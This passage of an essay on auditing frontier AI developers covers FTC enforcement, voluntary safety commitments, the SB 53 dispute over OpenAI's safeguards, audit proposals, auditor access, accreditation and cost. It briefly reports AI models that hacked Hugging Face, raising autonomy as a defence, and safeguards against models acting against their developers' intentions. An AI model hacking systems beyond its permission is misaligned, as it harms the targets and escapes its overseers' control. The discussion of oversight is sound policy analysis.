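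Certifiers can also face legal action. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked those sites every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and the company agreed to pay $200,000. An auditor that advertised quarterly tests of AI models but didn't carry them out would risk a similar case.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under its general powers. Instead, it obtains an order and can then seek roughly $53,000 for each violation of it. If a company makes no claims, the FTC has nothing to check. The accord may help, since it has led six companies to make public promises with dates. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders, so he presumably knows the promises well.

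### How developers have kept their promises

Sixteen AI companies signed eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including commitments on outside testing, reporting vulnerabilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Jennifer Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half.

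The companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the other five averaged about 54%. The scores measure disclosure, so outsiders can't tell a company that keeps its promise without disclosing it from one that doesn't keep it. New York City's law on hiring software has the same problem.

xAI also missed a deadline it had set for itself. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said it would release a revised version within three months, but it released that version in August, about three months late. No official punished the company. The accord's deadlines have no more legal force than xAI's did, though missing them would embarrass a company that had promised the president it would meet them.

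In an early test of SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not implemented them. OpenAI denied the accusation, saying that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

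The dispute was thus about how to read a document that OpenAI had written. A watchdog can't take such a question to court, because only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with the company's published report on the model, which is more than outsiders could do with most earlier promises, but the Midas Project had no right to see the tests behind the report.

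Private lawsuits are another way to check compliance. A class action accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law when its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. According to a New York Times report on internal emails, which Duball also cites, OpenAI's executives ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack. So far journalists and the developers' own disclosures have revealed at least as much about such failures as official inspections have. Courts could reveal more by ordering companies to hand over records, but only after somebody has suffered harm and sued.

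### Proposals for proper audits

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several kinds of audit that would give outsiders more information. The researchers disagree mostly about how much auditors should see and what they should try to find out.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outsider check whether a developer follows its own framework. The review doesn't judge the framework itself, so a developer with a lax one could still get an excellent review. The paper describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, and a company could start with the minimalist one. Such reviews would suit SB 53 well, since the attorney general also has to determine whether a developer follows its own framework.

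Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to check a developer's claims and also judge its systems and practices against outside standards. They define four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. They recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Brundage leads an institute that promotes such audits, so he is not a neutral judge of the need for them, but customers could at least use the levels to see how thorough an audit had been.

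**Access.** The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Suppose a developer says that it tested a model for help with biological weapons before release, and that the model was safe:

- To confirm that the test took place, the auditor needs dated records and interviews with staff.
- To judge whether the test was any good, the auditor needs to run other tests, preferably on a version without the usual refusals.
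- To rule out a more dangerous model that the developer has not mentioned, the auditor needs to see how the company uses its computers.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts to a model will miss too much. It recommends letting them examine the model's inner workings, documents about its training, and the developer's own test results.

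Most proposals ask auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, and some would bar them from auditing controls they helped design. Stopping audited companies from choosing their auditors or paying them directly, as the Gujarat experiment did, would be more effective. The accord doesn't stop companies from doing either. Six companies could still pay into a common fund that hires the auditors, so that none of them could dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.

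**Accreditation.** *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) suggests that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. The Great American AI Act, a federal bill, contains a related idea called independent verification organisations, but the bill is still a draft, so no developer has to use one under it now. Licensing would deal with Desai's complaint that anybody can call themselves an auditor. But SOC 2's problem with lenient auditors could recur if developers chose among the licensed organisations. The government would therefore have to repeat some audits and withdraw the licence of any organisation that had missed obvious faults.

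If an audit took 20 specialists half a year, at $400,000 each per year, it would cost $4 million. That is 0.01% of revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion and 0.8% for one that earns $500 million. The largest developers can't reasonably object to the cost. They may have a better objection to the time, since a company that releases a model every two months can't wait six months for each report. Auditors could examine the developer's safeguards once a year and run a shorter set of tests on each new model.

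### Secrecy and scarce expertise

Developers have a serious reason to limit auditors' access, because their models are valuable and a thief who copied one could remove its safeguards. If each outside audit had an independent 1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in ten audits would be 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge this risk, as well as the risk that a bad review could damage a company's reputation. The risk to reputation is a weak objection, because an audit that can't embarrass a company won't change much.

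Auditors can avoid much of the security risk by working in the developer's offices, on its computers, and taking nothing away. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards along these lines. The developer would then control the auditors' equipment, which is acceptable for an ordinary check but not if the auditors suspect deliberate deception. In that case, they would need some way to confirm that the model they are testing is the one customers use.

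Secrecy about the results is harder to justify. An auditor can withhold the details of a flaw until the developer has fixed it and still publish what it examined, what it left out and whether it found serious problems. Under the accord, the audit results go to a committee of the company's own board, so customers and regulators may know in January that every signatory has an auditor but still not know a year later what any auditor found.

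Few people outside the leading developers know how to test a frontier model thoroughly, and the developers can pay them more than an auditor or a government can. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) compared several high-risk industries and concluded that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. Many of the best candidates would come from the companies being audited, so making them wait before auditing a former employer would worsen the shortage.

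The shortage is less severe for some parts of the work. An experienced accountant can check whether a manager approved a release or whether the company reported an incident on time, without knowing how to attack a model. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. If accountants examined the controls and evidence, the few people who can evaluate models could spend their time evaluating them.
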